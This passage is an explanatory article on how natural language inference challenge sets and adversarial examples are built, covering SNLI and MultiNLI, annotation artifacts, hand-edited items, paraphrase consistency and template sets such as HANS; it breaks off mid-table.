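# Hand-written challenge sets and automatically generated adversarial examples for natural language inference: how they are built and what each can show

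## Natural language inference items and the choices in editing them

Natural language inference (NLI), also known by the older name recognizing textual entailment (RTE), is the task of deciding what one short text implies about another. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, usually a sentence each, and a system must choose one of three labels: *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* if the premise leaves it open. Researchers have long used the task to test whether programs understand language, but ordinary items turned out to be a weaker test than they seemed because of how people had written them. Researchers therefore began to edit items, changing or adding a few words, to see whether models would still answer correctly.

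*A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) reprints an example with the premise "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog". The hypothesis "A woman is on the phone" is an entailment. "A woman is walking her dog" is neutral, because she appears to be standing still and the dog may belong to someone else. "A woman is sleeping" is a contradiction.

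### The two main datasets

That item comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Earlier collections were small. Linguists wrote about 350 items for FraCaS in the 1990s, and the sets from the later RTE challenges held fewer than a thousand each. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, wanted enough data to train neural networks and collected 570,152 pairs. The premises are captions from Flickr30k, a collection of photographs captioned by crowd workers, and about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the examples that there are animals outdoors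 (true), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (possibly true), and that the pets are sitting on a couch (false).

The first label of each pair is the one its writer intended. For about a tenth of the corpus, including all the test items, four more workers each chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label, which is treated as correct. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs. On 2% no label reached three votes, and Bowman and colleagues left those pairs out of their experiments. On a further 6.8% the majority chose a different label from the writer's. Anyone who edits an item and records the intended label without a second opinion has reason to expect a roughly similar rate of disagreement.

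SNLI's premises are photo captions, which describe concrete scenes in short sentences and seldom involve time, belief or possibility. By 2017 the best models were within a few points of human accuracy on it. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI in response. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations, government documents and travel guides. Five genres appear only in the development and test data, so models are also tested on kinds of text absent from the training data. Workers wrote hypotheses and voted on labels as they had for SNLI, and agreement was almost identical, with 58.2% of the validated pairs unanimous.

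### What the labels record

In formal semantics, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world in which the premise is true. NLI datasets have never used that standard. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski trace the working definition to the first RTE challenge, whose organisers counted a pair as entailment if a typical reader with ordinary background knowledge would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". Some linguists objected that this left the role of world knowledge undefined and failed to distinguish different kinds of inference. Christopher Manning, later one of SNLI's creators, replied that annotation should come naturally to untrained people and that models should learn the inferences people make in practice. The large datasets followed Manning's approach, and the instructions for both SNLI and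 MultiNLI asked writers to use the text and "what you know about the world".

Strict logic is therefore an imperfect guide to the labels. *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic* (2021) discusses an SNLI pair in which people look at black-and-white photos in one sentence and admire old photographs in the other. The gold label is entailment, but the paper's system predicted neutral. The paper defends this prediction, arguing that people can look at a photo without admiring it and that a black-and-white photo may be new. The defence is logically sound, but the prediction still counts as an error. Formal reasoning tests avoid this problem. For example, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, set problems in a logical notation that lets a program check every step of an answer. No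 such checker exists for NLI, where the correct label depends on how readers understand the sentences.

Labels in these datasets also depend on whether the two sentences are assumed to describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues pair a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific with the same sentence about the Atlantic. The two contradict each other if both are about one sinking, and are neutral if there may have been two. If annotators never assume a shared event, hardly any sentences except sweeping universal claims can contradict each other. If they always assume one, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about having a sandwich for lunch. SNLI assumes a shared event and reduces this second problem by making both sentences captions of a single photo. Even the label for the sleeping woman in the first example depends on this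 assumption, because a second woman could be asleep nearby.

The convention can produce labels that look odd outside the dataset. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an SNLI premise about a race car starting up in front of a crowd, paired with the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators chose contradiction, but the pair would be neutral without the same-event assumption. Chen and colleagues found ambiguous reference in about 47% of the 500 SNLI items they examined. That figure is probably too high for SNLI as a whole, because the items came from ChaosNLI, a relabelled collection that took only items whose original majority was three votes out of five (*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, 2026).

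Models trained on such data learn the convention. Chen and colleagues trained a model on five NLI datasets and gave it factual claims paired with retrieved Wikipedia sentences, many of them about something else. Fewer than one in six of its "contradiction" answers were right. Because the pairs came from cases where another NLI model had already answered entailment or contradiction, the result illustrates the error but doesn't estimate how often it occurs in general. When someone edits an item, swapping one place name for another can create a contradiction by convention alone, while making the hypothesis read like a description of some other scene may tip readers towards neutral.

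### Annotation artifacts and the case for edited items

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier to label NLI items from the hypothesis alone, which in principle should be impossible. The classifier represents a text by its words and word pairs. On SNLI it reached 67.0% accuracy, where always guessing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% for the genres in the training data and 52.3% for the others, where the same guessing strategy gives about 35%.

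The clues are habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information with each label,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)},$$

which is large when word *w* turns up with label *c* more often than chance would predict. Writers made entailments by generalising, so *animal*, *instrument* and *outdoors* point to entailment. They made neutral hypotheses by adding a plausible detail or a purpose, which brings in words such as *tall*, *sad* and *because*. For contradictions they reached for *nobody* and *no*, or for *sleeping*, which conflicts with almost any activity. Length is informative too, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral. Some of this probably goes back to the instructions, whose model entailment contained both "animals" and "outdoors". Patterns of this kind, which allow a model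 to guess labels without comparing the two sentences, are annotation artifacts.

A classifier's ability to guess labels from the hypothesis alone does not prove that full NLI models do the same. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("Easy") and wrong ("Hard"), and ran three leading models on both parts. The best model scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. Easy items may also be easier for other reasons, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to artifacts. However, it is large, and it appeared for all three models on both datasets.

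Stronger classifiers can label more items correctly from the hypothesis alone. Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PECO*, trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on hypotheses alone and got 71.6% on SNLI and about 60% on MultiNLI. The best models given both sentences then scored around 92 to 93%. Having a machine write the hypotheses does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports artifacts in hypotheses from several language models, and signs that these artifacts are similar across models. SNLI itself has not changed, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the hypothesis words most tied to contradiction.

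Ordinary test data cannot expose a model that relies on such clues. In the standard evaluation that Potts describes in *Analysis methods in NLP*, researchers create a dataset by a single process and then divide it into training and test parts. The writers' habits are in both parts, so a model that learned them scores well. Deleting the easy items is a poor remedy. Gururangan and colleagues observe that removing every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, where it becomes a new clue. Potts describes the alternative of building a separate test set from examples known or suspected to be hard for the system. When such a set probes a particular suspected weakness, it is called a challenge set. Making these examples by editing an existing test item, the seed item, has the further advantage that most of the text stays constant, so a change in the model's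 answer must come from the edited words.

### Two kinds of edit

Write $y^*(p,h)$ for the true label of premise *p* and hypothesis *h*, meaning the label that careful readers would give under the dataset's conventions, and $f(p,h)$ for the model's answer. The gold label is an estimate of $y^*$ from a handful of votes. (Treating $y^*$ as a single value is a simplification, because on some items readers go on disagreeing however many of them one asks.) An edit turns the seed item $(p,h)$ into $(p',h')$. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, separate two tests, which for NLI come to this:

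- **Label-preserving:** $y^*(p',h')=y^*(p,h)$. A model that answered the seed item correctly should not change its answer, so $f(p',h')=f(p,h)$.
- **Label-changing:** $y^*(p',h')\neq y^*(p,h)$. The model's answer should change with the label, so $f(p',h')=y^*(p',h')$.

One word in the phone item is enough to show both.

| | Premise | Hypothesis | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed item | A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog. | A woman is on the phone. | Entailment |
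| Label-preserving edit | *(unchanged)* | A **person** is on the phone. | Entailment |
| Label-changing edit | A **person** is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog. | *(unchanged)* | Neutral |

The same substitution weakens a claim the premise already supports when it is made in the hypothesis, but removes information needed to support the hypothesis when it is made in the premise. Preserving the label is therefore different from preserving the meaning, a distinction that Wang and colleagues draw for language tasks in general. It matters more in NLI than in single-input tasks because the label describes the relation between two sentences, so an editor has to check every change to one sentence against the other.

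If a model changes a correct answer after a label-preserving edit, the edited item is an adversarial example in the usual sense. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call such examples "fickle". They call an example "obstinate" when the edit changes the true label but the model's answer does not change. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) uses the terms "sensitivity" and "invariance", respectively, for the same pair. With three labels, a model can also fail a label-changing test by switching to the wrong label, for example from entailment to contradiction when neutral is correct.

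A model that ignores the premise shows why label-preserving edits cannot replace label-changing ones as a test. Its answer depends on the hypothesis alone, so no edit to the premise can change it. If the model was right on the seed item, it passes every label-preserving edit to the premise and fails every label-changing one. In experiments on NLI and paraphrase identification, Chen, Ji and Evans found a related trade-off in training. Standard methods for making a model less fickle (less likely to change its answer after a label-preserving edit) can make it more obstinate (more likely to keep its answer after a label-changing one).

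### Three choices

A builder first chooses whether the edit keeps the label, which determines which failure the test can detect. The second choice is who or what makes the edit: a researcher, a crowd worker, a fixed rule or template, a search program, or a language model asked for a rewrite. People can judge whether the label still holds as they write, but they are slow, and their habits easily become clues to the label, as happened in SNLI. A rule produces thousands of items with little effort, but it also edits sentences for which it gives the wrong label.

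The third choice is whether to consult a model while editing. This is separate from the second choice, although the two look like one when Wang and colleagues sort methods for finding failures into those that start from human knowledge and error analysis and those that rely on a model. A crowd worker can keep rewriting a hypothesis until the target model, the one under attack, gets it wrong, and a program can apply a synonym list without running a model. Consulting the target model finds errors faster, but it produces items that this model was bound to do badly on, so its error rate on them is weak evidence of how common such errors are.

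Most of the familiar methods combine these choices. In a typical automatic attack, a program edits the item without changing its label and queries the target model at every step. To build a contrast set, people make small edits by hand that usually change the label, without querying any model.

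## Writing label-preserving items by hand

The most direct way to make label-preserving items is to rewrite existing ones by hand and check that the correct label still applies. Achard (2024) did this alone and on a small scale in *Teaching a Language Model to Distinguish Between Similar Details*, so the method and its weak points are easy to see.

### The procedure

The target model was ELECTRA-small, a compact pretrained language model from 2020. After training on SNLI it labelled 89.2% of the test items correctly. Achard edited by hand because automatic paraphrasing, or adding text to an item, offers no general guarantee that an NLI label survives. The work had four steps:

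1. Edit some items and run the model on each version, looking for changes that make its answer wrong while the true label stays the same.
2. Sort the successful edits into types of error.
3. Put the model away, so that its answers cannot decide which items enter the final set.
4. Take new seed items and edit them in the same ways.

In the last step, Achard drew 100 contradictions at random from SNLI's test data, edited each one and kept "contradiction" as its label. ELECTRA-small classified 62 of the edited items correctly.

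The resulting challenge set tests one suspected weakness, that the model misses contradictions when the two sentences share many words or ideas. Achard also looked for this weakness in unedited test items, averaging the word vectors (lists of numbers that represent word meanings) in each sentence to get a rough measure of how similar the premise and hypothesis were. The most similar pairs made up a larger share of the model's wrong answers than of its right ones, so the editing alone did not produce the weakness.

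### Whether the labels hold

Achard describes three types of edit and gives an example of each. Bold marks the new words. In the last item, "on top of" replaces "outside of".

| Edit | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored negation | A skateboarder skates in the pool **and doesn't swim**. | A skate swims in the pool. |
| Abstract detail | Two men workers doing their job with their supervisor **but want to eat lunch**. | Two men are taking their lunch break **with their supervisor**. |
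| Changed preposition | A worker is working **on top of** a restaurant. | A worker is working in a restaurant. |

The model predicted "contradiction" for all three seed items and "entailment" for all three edited versions. In SNLI, "contradiction" is correct only if the hypothesis is definitely false of the scene the premise describes.

The skateboarder item passes. Its edited premise now explicitly rules out the hypothesis, which makes the contradiction plainer. The odd word "skate" was already in the seed item and is probably a slip for "skater". Reading it as the fish would not change the label, since a fish could not swim in a pool dry enough to skate in.

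The lunch item also passes, with slightly more room for doubt. The premise doesn't state that the men are not on their break. Readers infer it from "doing their job" and from the men still wanting lunch, but someone who pictures a working lunch might choose neutral. Separately, Achard changed both sentences, so the model's error may come from the repeated "with their supervisor" and have little to do with the abstract idea of wanting something. Testing each change alone would settle this.

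The restaurant item is the weakest because "outside of" is the direct opposite of "in", whereas "on top of" only usually excludes it. A waiter on a restaurant's roof terrace, for example, is arguably in the restaurant. Most annotators would probably still choose contradiction, but I doubt all of them would.

In *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension*, Kim, Patel and colleagues (2019) asked three crowd workers to label NLI items in which a program had swapped prepositions at random. Pairs of workers agreed 54.7% of the time, and all three agreed on 32.1% of the items, the lowest figures for any of the study's nine test sets. A careful writer should do better than random swaps, but preposition edits still need a second reader.

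No second reader checked Achard's labels. This matters for the score because wrong labels tend to be concentrated among the items a model appears to get wrong. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) shows this for film reviews. Crowd workers replaced words to mislead a sentiment classifier, with instructions to preserve the meaning. Independent raters still saw the original sentiment in 90% of the edited reviews where the classifier's answer did not change, but in only 58% of those where it did, so many of the edits that appeared to fool the classifier had changed the sentiment. The problem is probably milder in Achard's set, because those workers saw the classifier's response after every edit and Achard did not while writing the final set.

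If nine of Achard's 100 labels were wrong (close to SNLI's own rate of unconfirmed labels) and all nine were among the model's 38 apparent errors, the model would have scored 62 out of 91 on the remaining items. That is 68%, still far below 89.2%.

### Retraining on more edited items

Achard then wrote another 100 contradictions of the same types, this time from SNLI's training data, to see whether a little extra training would remove the weakness. The main run mixed them with 100 ordinary entailments and 100 ordinary neutral items. Two other runs were controls. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Similar contradictions" are unedited SNLI test items with a similarity of at least 0.8 on Achard's measure.

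| Extra training items | All SNLI test items | Similar contradictions | Hand-edited set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2 | 91.2 | 62 |
| 300 ordinary | 89.1 | 90.6 | 62 |
| 100 hand-edited | 88.4 | 93.7 | 72 |
| 100 hand-edited and 200 ordinary | 88.9 | 92.9 | 75 |

The run with 300 ordinary items shows that extra training alone does not raise the score. Whether the other gains could be luck depends on how often the models disagree. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same items. If *b* is the number of items that only the retrained model gets right, and *c* the number that only the original gets right, the test computes

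$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. For the rise from 62 to 75, *b* − *c* is 13, and the result is significant if the two models disagree on no more than 43 of the 100 items. The gap between 72 and 75 cannot be significant no matter how many items the models disagree on, so the experiment gives no real evidence that mixing in ordinary items helped on the edited set.

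It is less certain what the model learned. Both scores that rose were on sets containing only contradictions, while the score covering all three labels fell. A model that had only become more likely to answer "contradiction" would produce the same pattern. The mixed run makes this explanation less likely, because two thirds of its items had other labels. But every hand-edited training item was a contradiction, so the model may have learned to associate the writer's editing style with that label. Adding hand-edited entailment and neutral items to both the training and test sets would distinguish between these explanations.

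### One label and a hundred items

A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 100% on Achard's test set. Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, found a less extreme version of this problem in real models. They took SNLI contradictions containing a pair of opposites, such as "sunset" in the premise and "sunrise" in the hypothesis, and swapped the two words. The items remained contradictions, and the accuracy of a model called ESIM fell only from 97.0% to 93.3%. They then replaced one of the opposites with a word related to the other, for example changing "young" to "aged" in an item about an elderly woman. About half of the new items were no longer contradictions. ESIM got 131 of 294 such items wrong in one version of the test, and in 100 of those errors it repeated its earlier answer. Much of its apparent robustness came from insensitivity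 to the edit. If the seed items are drawn from all three labels, a constant answer no longer scores well, but detecting insensitivity also requires edits that change the label.

The comparison with 89.2% is also imprecise, since that figure covers all three labels. A better baseline is the model's accuracy on the same 100 items before editing. If that was close to its 91.2% on similar contradictions, about nine of the 38 errors predate the edits. Counting only the answers that changed from right to wrong would isolate the effect of the edits.

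Then there is sampling error. For a proportion $\hat p$ measured on *n* items, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 62 out of 100 it runs from about 52% to 71%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend this interval for small test sets. In their simulations with 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The two methods nearly agree for a score of 62%, but they part ways near the extremes. For a perfect score the textbook interval has no width at all, while Wilson's runs from 96% to 100%.

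Even the top of Achard's interval is well below the model's ordinary accuracy, so 100 items were enough to reveal a large drop. They are too few to answer finer questions, such as which type of edit is hardest. With 33 items of each type, each score would have a margin of error of about 16 points, and reducing that to three points would take about 1,000 items per score. Small sets also make it hard to rank good models. Card and colleagues estimated that on WNLI, an NLI test with 147 items, a new model would need to beat the leader by about five points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

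The interval covers only chance variation in which items Achard wrote. Another writer might have found different weaknesses or written easier items. Detecting such differences requires several writers, with a separate score for each one's items, rather than more items from Achard.

### Larger sets with independent checks

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, used many writers and checked every item. They wanted to know whether a model would still get a problem right if the problem's author had worded it differently. Their 1,000 problems come from two tasks related to NLI, each with two possible answers. In defeasible NLI, a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if a woman is bowling and the hypothesis is that she is getting a strike, a sentence saying that the ball fell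 in the gutter makes the hypothesis less likely. In abductive NLI, the model picks the better of two explanations for a pair of observations.

Three crowd workers each wrote three paraphrases per problem, changing only the new sentence or the explanations. As they typed, a display showed how much their wording overlapped with the original, to encourage variety. The paraphrases could add small details as long as the details fitted the situation and did not change the label. For example, in a problem about a man smiling at a grocery checkout, "The man got a discount" could become "The man saved 10% with a coupon".

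One of the authors then read every paraphrase in context and kept 7,782, or about 86% of the 9,000 that this design would yield. A paraphrase can easily flip the label. In one rejected example, the hypothesis was that it is okay to cancel a job interview, and the original sentence, about being too lazy to get out of bed, weakened it. The worker's paraphrase said the person felt sick, which is a good reason to cancel and so strengthens the hypothesis.

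Another author and two outsiders judged a sample of 100 paraphrases. Agreement among all four judges was 0.81 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They judged whether each paraphrase was acceptable rather than assigning labels from scratch. Blind labelling would be a stricter check, because a judge who knows the intended answer may find it easier to accept.

The study measures consistency, the probability that a model is either right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of the same problem. If $\theta$ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, then

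$$P_C=\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]+\mathbb{E}[(1-\theta)^2].$$

On the problems built from SNLI, a RoBERTa model had 84.6% accuracy and 90.1% consistency, after weighting to correct for how the problems were selected. In about one pair of paraphrases in ten, it got one right and the other wrong. By the study's formulas, wording accounts for about 38% of the variation in whether its answers were correct, and differences between problems account for the rest. Because the workers were not trying to cause errors, this figure, unlike Achard's 62%, estimates how much ordinary rewording matters. Consistency has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model can be consistently wrong: a simple word-based model was 100% consistent on the abductive problems but got only 52.4% of them right.

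Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022) show in *Not another Negation Benchmark* how a much smaller set can include all three labels. They took premises from a grammar of English and wrote 258 items about negation that affects only part of a sentence, as in "They saw not one but three dolphins". They made new hypotheses by slightly changing each premise rather than making label-preserving edits to existing items, but their labelling method would suit either. Two of the authors labelled every item and reached a kappa of 0.86 before discussing their disagreements. They counted a hypothesis as entailed only if denying or doubting it after stating the premise sounded wrong, and adding it with "in fact" sounded redundant. On a strict score that credits a premise only when the model labels all of its hypotheses correctly, RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI got 12 of 48 premises right.

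When a type of edit often changes the label, relabeling the edited pairs is safer than assuming the old labels still hold. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes how Hossain and colleagues did this in 2020. They took 500 pairs from each of three NLI collections, made three new versions of each pair by adding negation to the main verbs, and had people label all the new versions.

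Language models can now do some of this checking instead of people. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) compared language models with crowd workers on 529 pairs of original and edited restaurant reviews. The model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of workers 92% of the time on whether an edit had changed the sentiment about the food or service. A single worker agreed with the others about as often. The study's full acceptance rule, which also covered fluency and other changes of meaning, discarded half of the edits whose labels were correct.

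### What writers contribute and what they leave out

A human writer can use the whole situation when deciding what to change. In one of Srikanth and colleagues' problems, a man buys a television and puts it where he wanted it. In an accepted paraphrase, a worker wrote that he mounted it on the wall. No list of synonyms would include that change, which is acceptable only because of the rest of the story. People can also notice weaknesses that nobody has listed. For example, Achard thought of adding wishes and plans because SNLI's photo captions mostly describe visible things.

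Srikanth and colleagues measured part of this advantage by having GPT-3 and a paraphrasing program rewrite the same sentences. They again removed invalid results, leaving 7,295 problems. In three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on the machine paraphrases than on the human ones. The people had changed more of the wording and sentence structure, so a test using only machine paraphrases would have made the model look more consistent. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they saw the full problem while the programs were given only the sentence to rewrite, and because the programs date from 2022 or earlier.

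Hand-written sets are also limited to what their writers think of. All of Achard's edits exploit similarity between the sentences, so the score doesn't measure errors with, say, numbers or dates. The edit types came from experiments on ELECTRA-small, and experiments on another model might have led to different ones. Truong and colleagues relied on small changes, which seldom produce a sensible neutral hypothesis, so they ended up with only 44 neutral items.

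Writers' habits can also become annotation artifacts, as they did in SNLI. Truong and colleagues checked for this by counting how often each type of edit occurred under each label. Adding or deleting a negative word made up a similar share of the edits under all three labels (27% to 33%). Changing a number made up 14% of the edits in neutral items but only 4% in the others, so a number change is a small clue to the neutral label.

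## Hand-designed rules and templates that generate items

Writing and checking every item by hand limits a set to a few hundred or a few thousand items. A less laborious method is for a person to design a rule whose output should have a known label, and for a program to apply the rule many times. The person judges the label once per rule instead of once per item, so the labels are reliable only to the extent that this judgement holds for sentences the person never saw.

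### Replacing one word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, wanted to know whether models trained on SNLI had learned simple facts about words. They took premises from SNLI's training data, replaced one word (or occasionally a short noun phrase), and used the result as the hypothesis. For example, they paired "The man is holding a saxophone" with "The man is holding an electric guitar". This rule doesn't preserve the label of a seed item, because it discards the original hypothesis. The relation between the old word and the new one has to supply the label:

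- A synonym or a more general word should give an entailment.
- A word that excludes the original should give a contradiction.

Glockner and colleagues ended up with a few neutral items without aiming for them, such as one in which a couple drinks "wine" in the premise and "champagne" in the hypothesis.

The difficult part is finding words that exclude each other. A man could hold two instruments, so the saxophone item is a contradiction only under SNLI's same-event convention and the added assumption that the caption mentions whatever is most prominent. Glockner and colleagues took most of their words from websites for English learners and grouped them by topic, such as colours, drinks, rooms and planets. They added antonyms from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, but only if the two words had similar word vectors. They also discarded hypotheses in which the new word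 formed a word pair that occurs fewer than ten times in Wikipedia. This filter was meant to catch errors such as replacing "Jordan" with "Syria" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. Every replacement word appears in SNLI's training data, so a model could not fail just because a word was new to it.

Three crowd workers then voted on the gold label for each pair the rule generated. They answered three yes/no questions: whether the sentences describe the same event, whether the hypothesis adds information, and whether it is incorrect or ungrammatical. A single "yes" to the last question removed the pair. A majority "no" to the first made it a contradiction. Otherwise, the pair was neutral if the hypothesis added information and entailment if it did not.

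The finished set has 8,193 items: 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral items. Fleiss's kappa was 0.61, slightly below SNLI's 0.67, yet estimated human accuracy was higher, at 94.1% against 87.7%. The lopsided labels probably explain the apparent conflict. Kappa is

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e},$$

where $\bar P$ is the share of pairs of judges who agree and $\bar P_e$ is the share expected by chance. When seven items in eight have the same label, chance agreement is already about 78%. If the individual votes followed the same proportions as the gold labels, a kappa of 0.61 means that pairs of workers agreed about 91% of the time. For SNLI, with its balanced labels, 0.67 corresponds to about 78%.

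Glockner and colleagues tested three models that learned only from SNLI and general-purpose word vectors, and a fourth, KIM, which adds WordNet relations to ESIM. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | SNLI test items | One-word replacements | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 51.9 | 32.8 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 | 23.8 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | 22.3 |
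| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 | 5.1 |

A simple program that looked up the two words in WordNet and ignored the rest of the sentence scored 85.8%. Always answering "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any system tested. Glockner and colleagues warn that this imbalance in the labels makes the set unsuitable for training or for use as a main test of NLI.

The results by word type are more informative than the totals. ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym items right but only 21.0% of those that swapped ordinals, such as "fifth" and "16th", and 3.3% of those that swapped planets. Glockner and colleagues attribute the synonym score to the near-identical sentences, which lead a model to answer "entailment" whatever the new word means. ESIM had apparently memorised particular opposites and had little ability to infer new ones. It scored 40.2% on word pairs it had never seen on opposite sides of a contradiction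 in training and 98.5% on pairs it had seen there at least 100 times.

Pretraining on large amounts of text mostly removed this weakness. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) reports 92.2% and 94.2% for two sizes of BERT, the 2018 language model from which RoBERTa was developed. *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (2019) also concludes that BERT and an early GPT model capture this kind of word knowledge.

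### Filling templates

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated both sentences of each item from scratch. They suspected that models judge entailment by shortcuts based on shared words, and built a set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three such shortcuts.

| Shortcut | What the premise supposedly entails | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
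|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it, and all three usually work on ordinary data. In MultiNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 cases where the lexical overlap shortcut gives the right answer and 261 where it doesn't. About half of the exceptions have a negative word only in the premise, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could handle those with a separate rule about negation.

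A HANS template is a sentence pattern with slots for words. One of them is

$$\text{The } N_1\ P\ \text{the } N_2\ V \;\nrightarrow\; \text{The } N_2\ V,$$

where the *N* slots take nouns, *P* a preposition and *V* a verb. It produces items such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" with "The actor ran". For each shortcut there are five templates in which the hypothesis follows and five in which it does not. With 1,000 items per template, the set has 30,000 items, half of them entailments.

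Generating whole sentences let McCoy and colleagues rule out some other explanations for errors. They chose nouns and verbs that combine sensibly, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis merely because it was absurd, such as one about a book reading a student. They also required each verb to occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in each grammatical pattern the template required.

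They used only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. If the premise is that a judge helped an actor, the hypothesis that the actor helped the judge can be labeled neutral, because both may be true, or contradiction, because the premise hints that the actor did not help. Merging neutral and contradiction avoids having to settle thousands of such cases by rule. When a three-label model is scored, both of those answers count as non-entailment.

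BERT, trained on MultiNLI, scored 84% on that dataset's test items. Its accuracy on HANS, in percent, depended almost entirely on the correct answer:

| Correct answer | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 95 | 99 | 98 |
| Non-entailment | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The average over all six parts is about 55%, compared with 50% for always answering "entailment". The other three models, Decomposable Attention, ESIM and SPINN (which uses parse trees), scored no more than 11% on any of the non-entailment parts.

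Including items with both labels makes the cause of the errors much clearer. BERT got essentially all the passive items right when the premise entailed the hypothesis and none when it did not. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words match would produce this result, while an inability to read passives would not explain why the errors fall on only one label.

McCoy and colleagues also tested people on part of the set. Crowd workers averaged 76%, well below the 92% that an earlier study found for workers on MultiNLI. The 76% covers only the 95 of 200 participants who answered all ten very easy control items correctly. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%. The labels are therefore correct by the rules of English, but they do not always match a typical reader's answer, which is how NLI datasets usually define a correct label. Some of the templates are known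 to mislead people. In an older experiment, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin.

The crowd workers' errors were spread evenly, with 75% accuracy on entailments and 77% on the rest, but BERT's were almost all in one direction. This imbalance is stronger evidence for the shortcuts than BERT's low average accuracy, because if the items were merely confusing, BERT's errors should have been spread in much the same way as the workers'.

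Training a model on templates can fix its errors on them without teaching it a rule that works on others. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new items from the same 30 templates to BERT's training data, it scored about 100% on every part of HANS. When they left some templates out of the added data, BERT still did well on some of the missing types, including sentences that begin with "probably" or "certainly". But when the only passives in the added data were ones whose hypothesis does not follow, it scored 0% on passives whose hypothesis does. It had probably learned to treat a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment, an annotation artifact created by the choice of templates. More recent models do much better without such training. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) reports 88% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with eight ordinary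 SNLI items in its prompt.

### Swapping antonyms and changing numbers

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, started from a model's actual errors. They took the best model of its type on MultiNLI, a version of the Residual-Stacked-Encoder, and sorted 100 of its errors on familiar genres by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Share of errors (%) |
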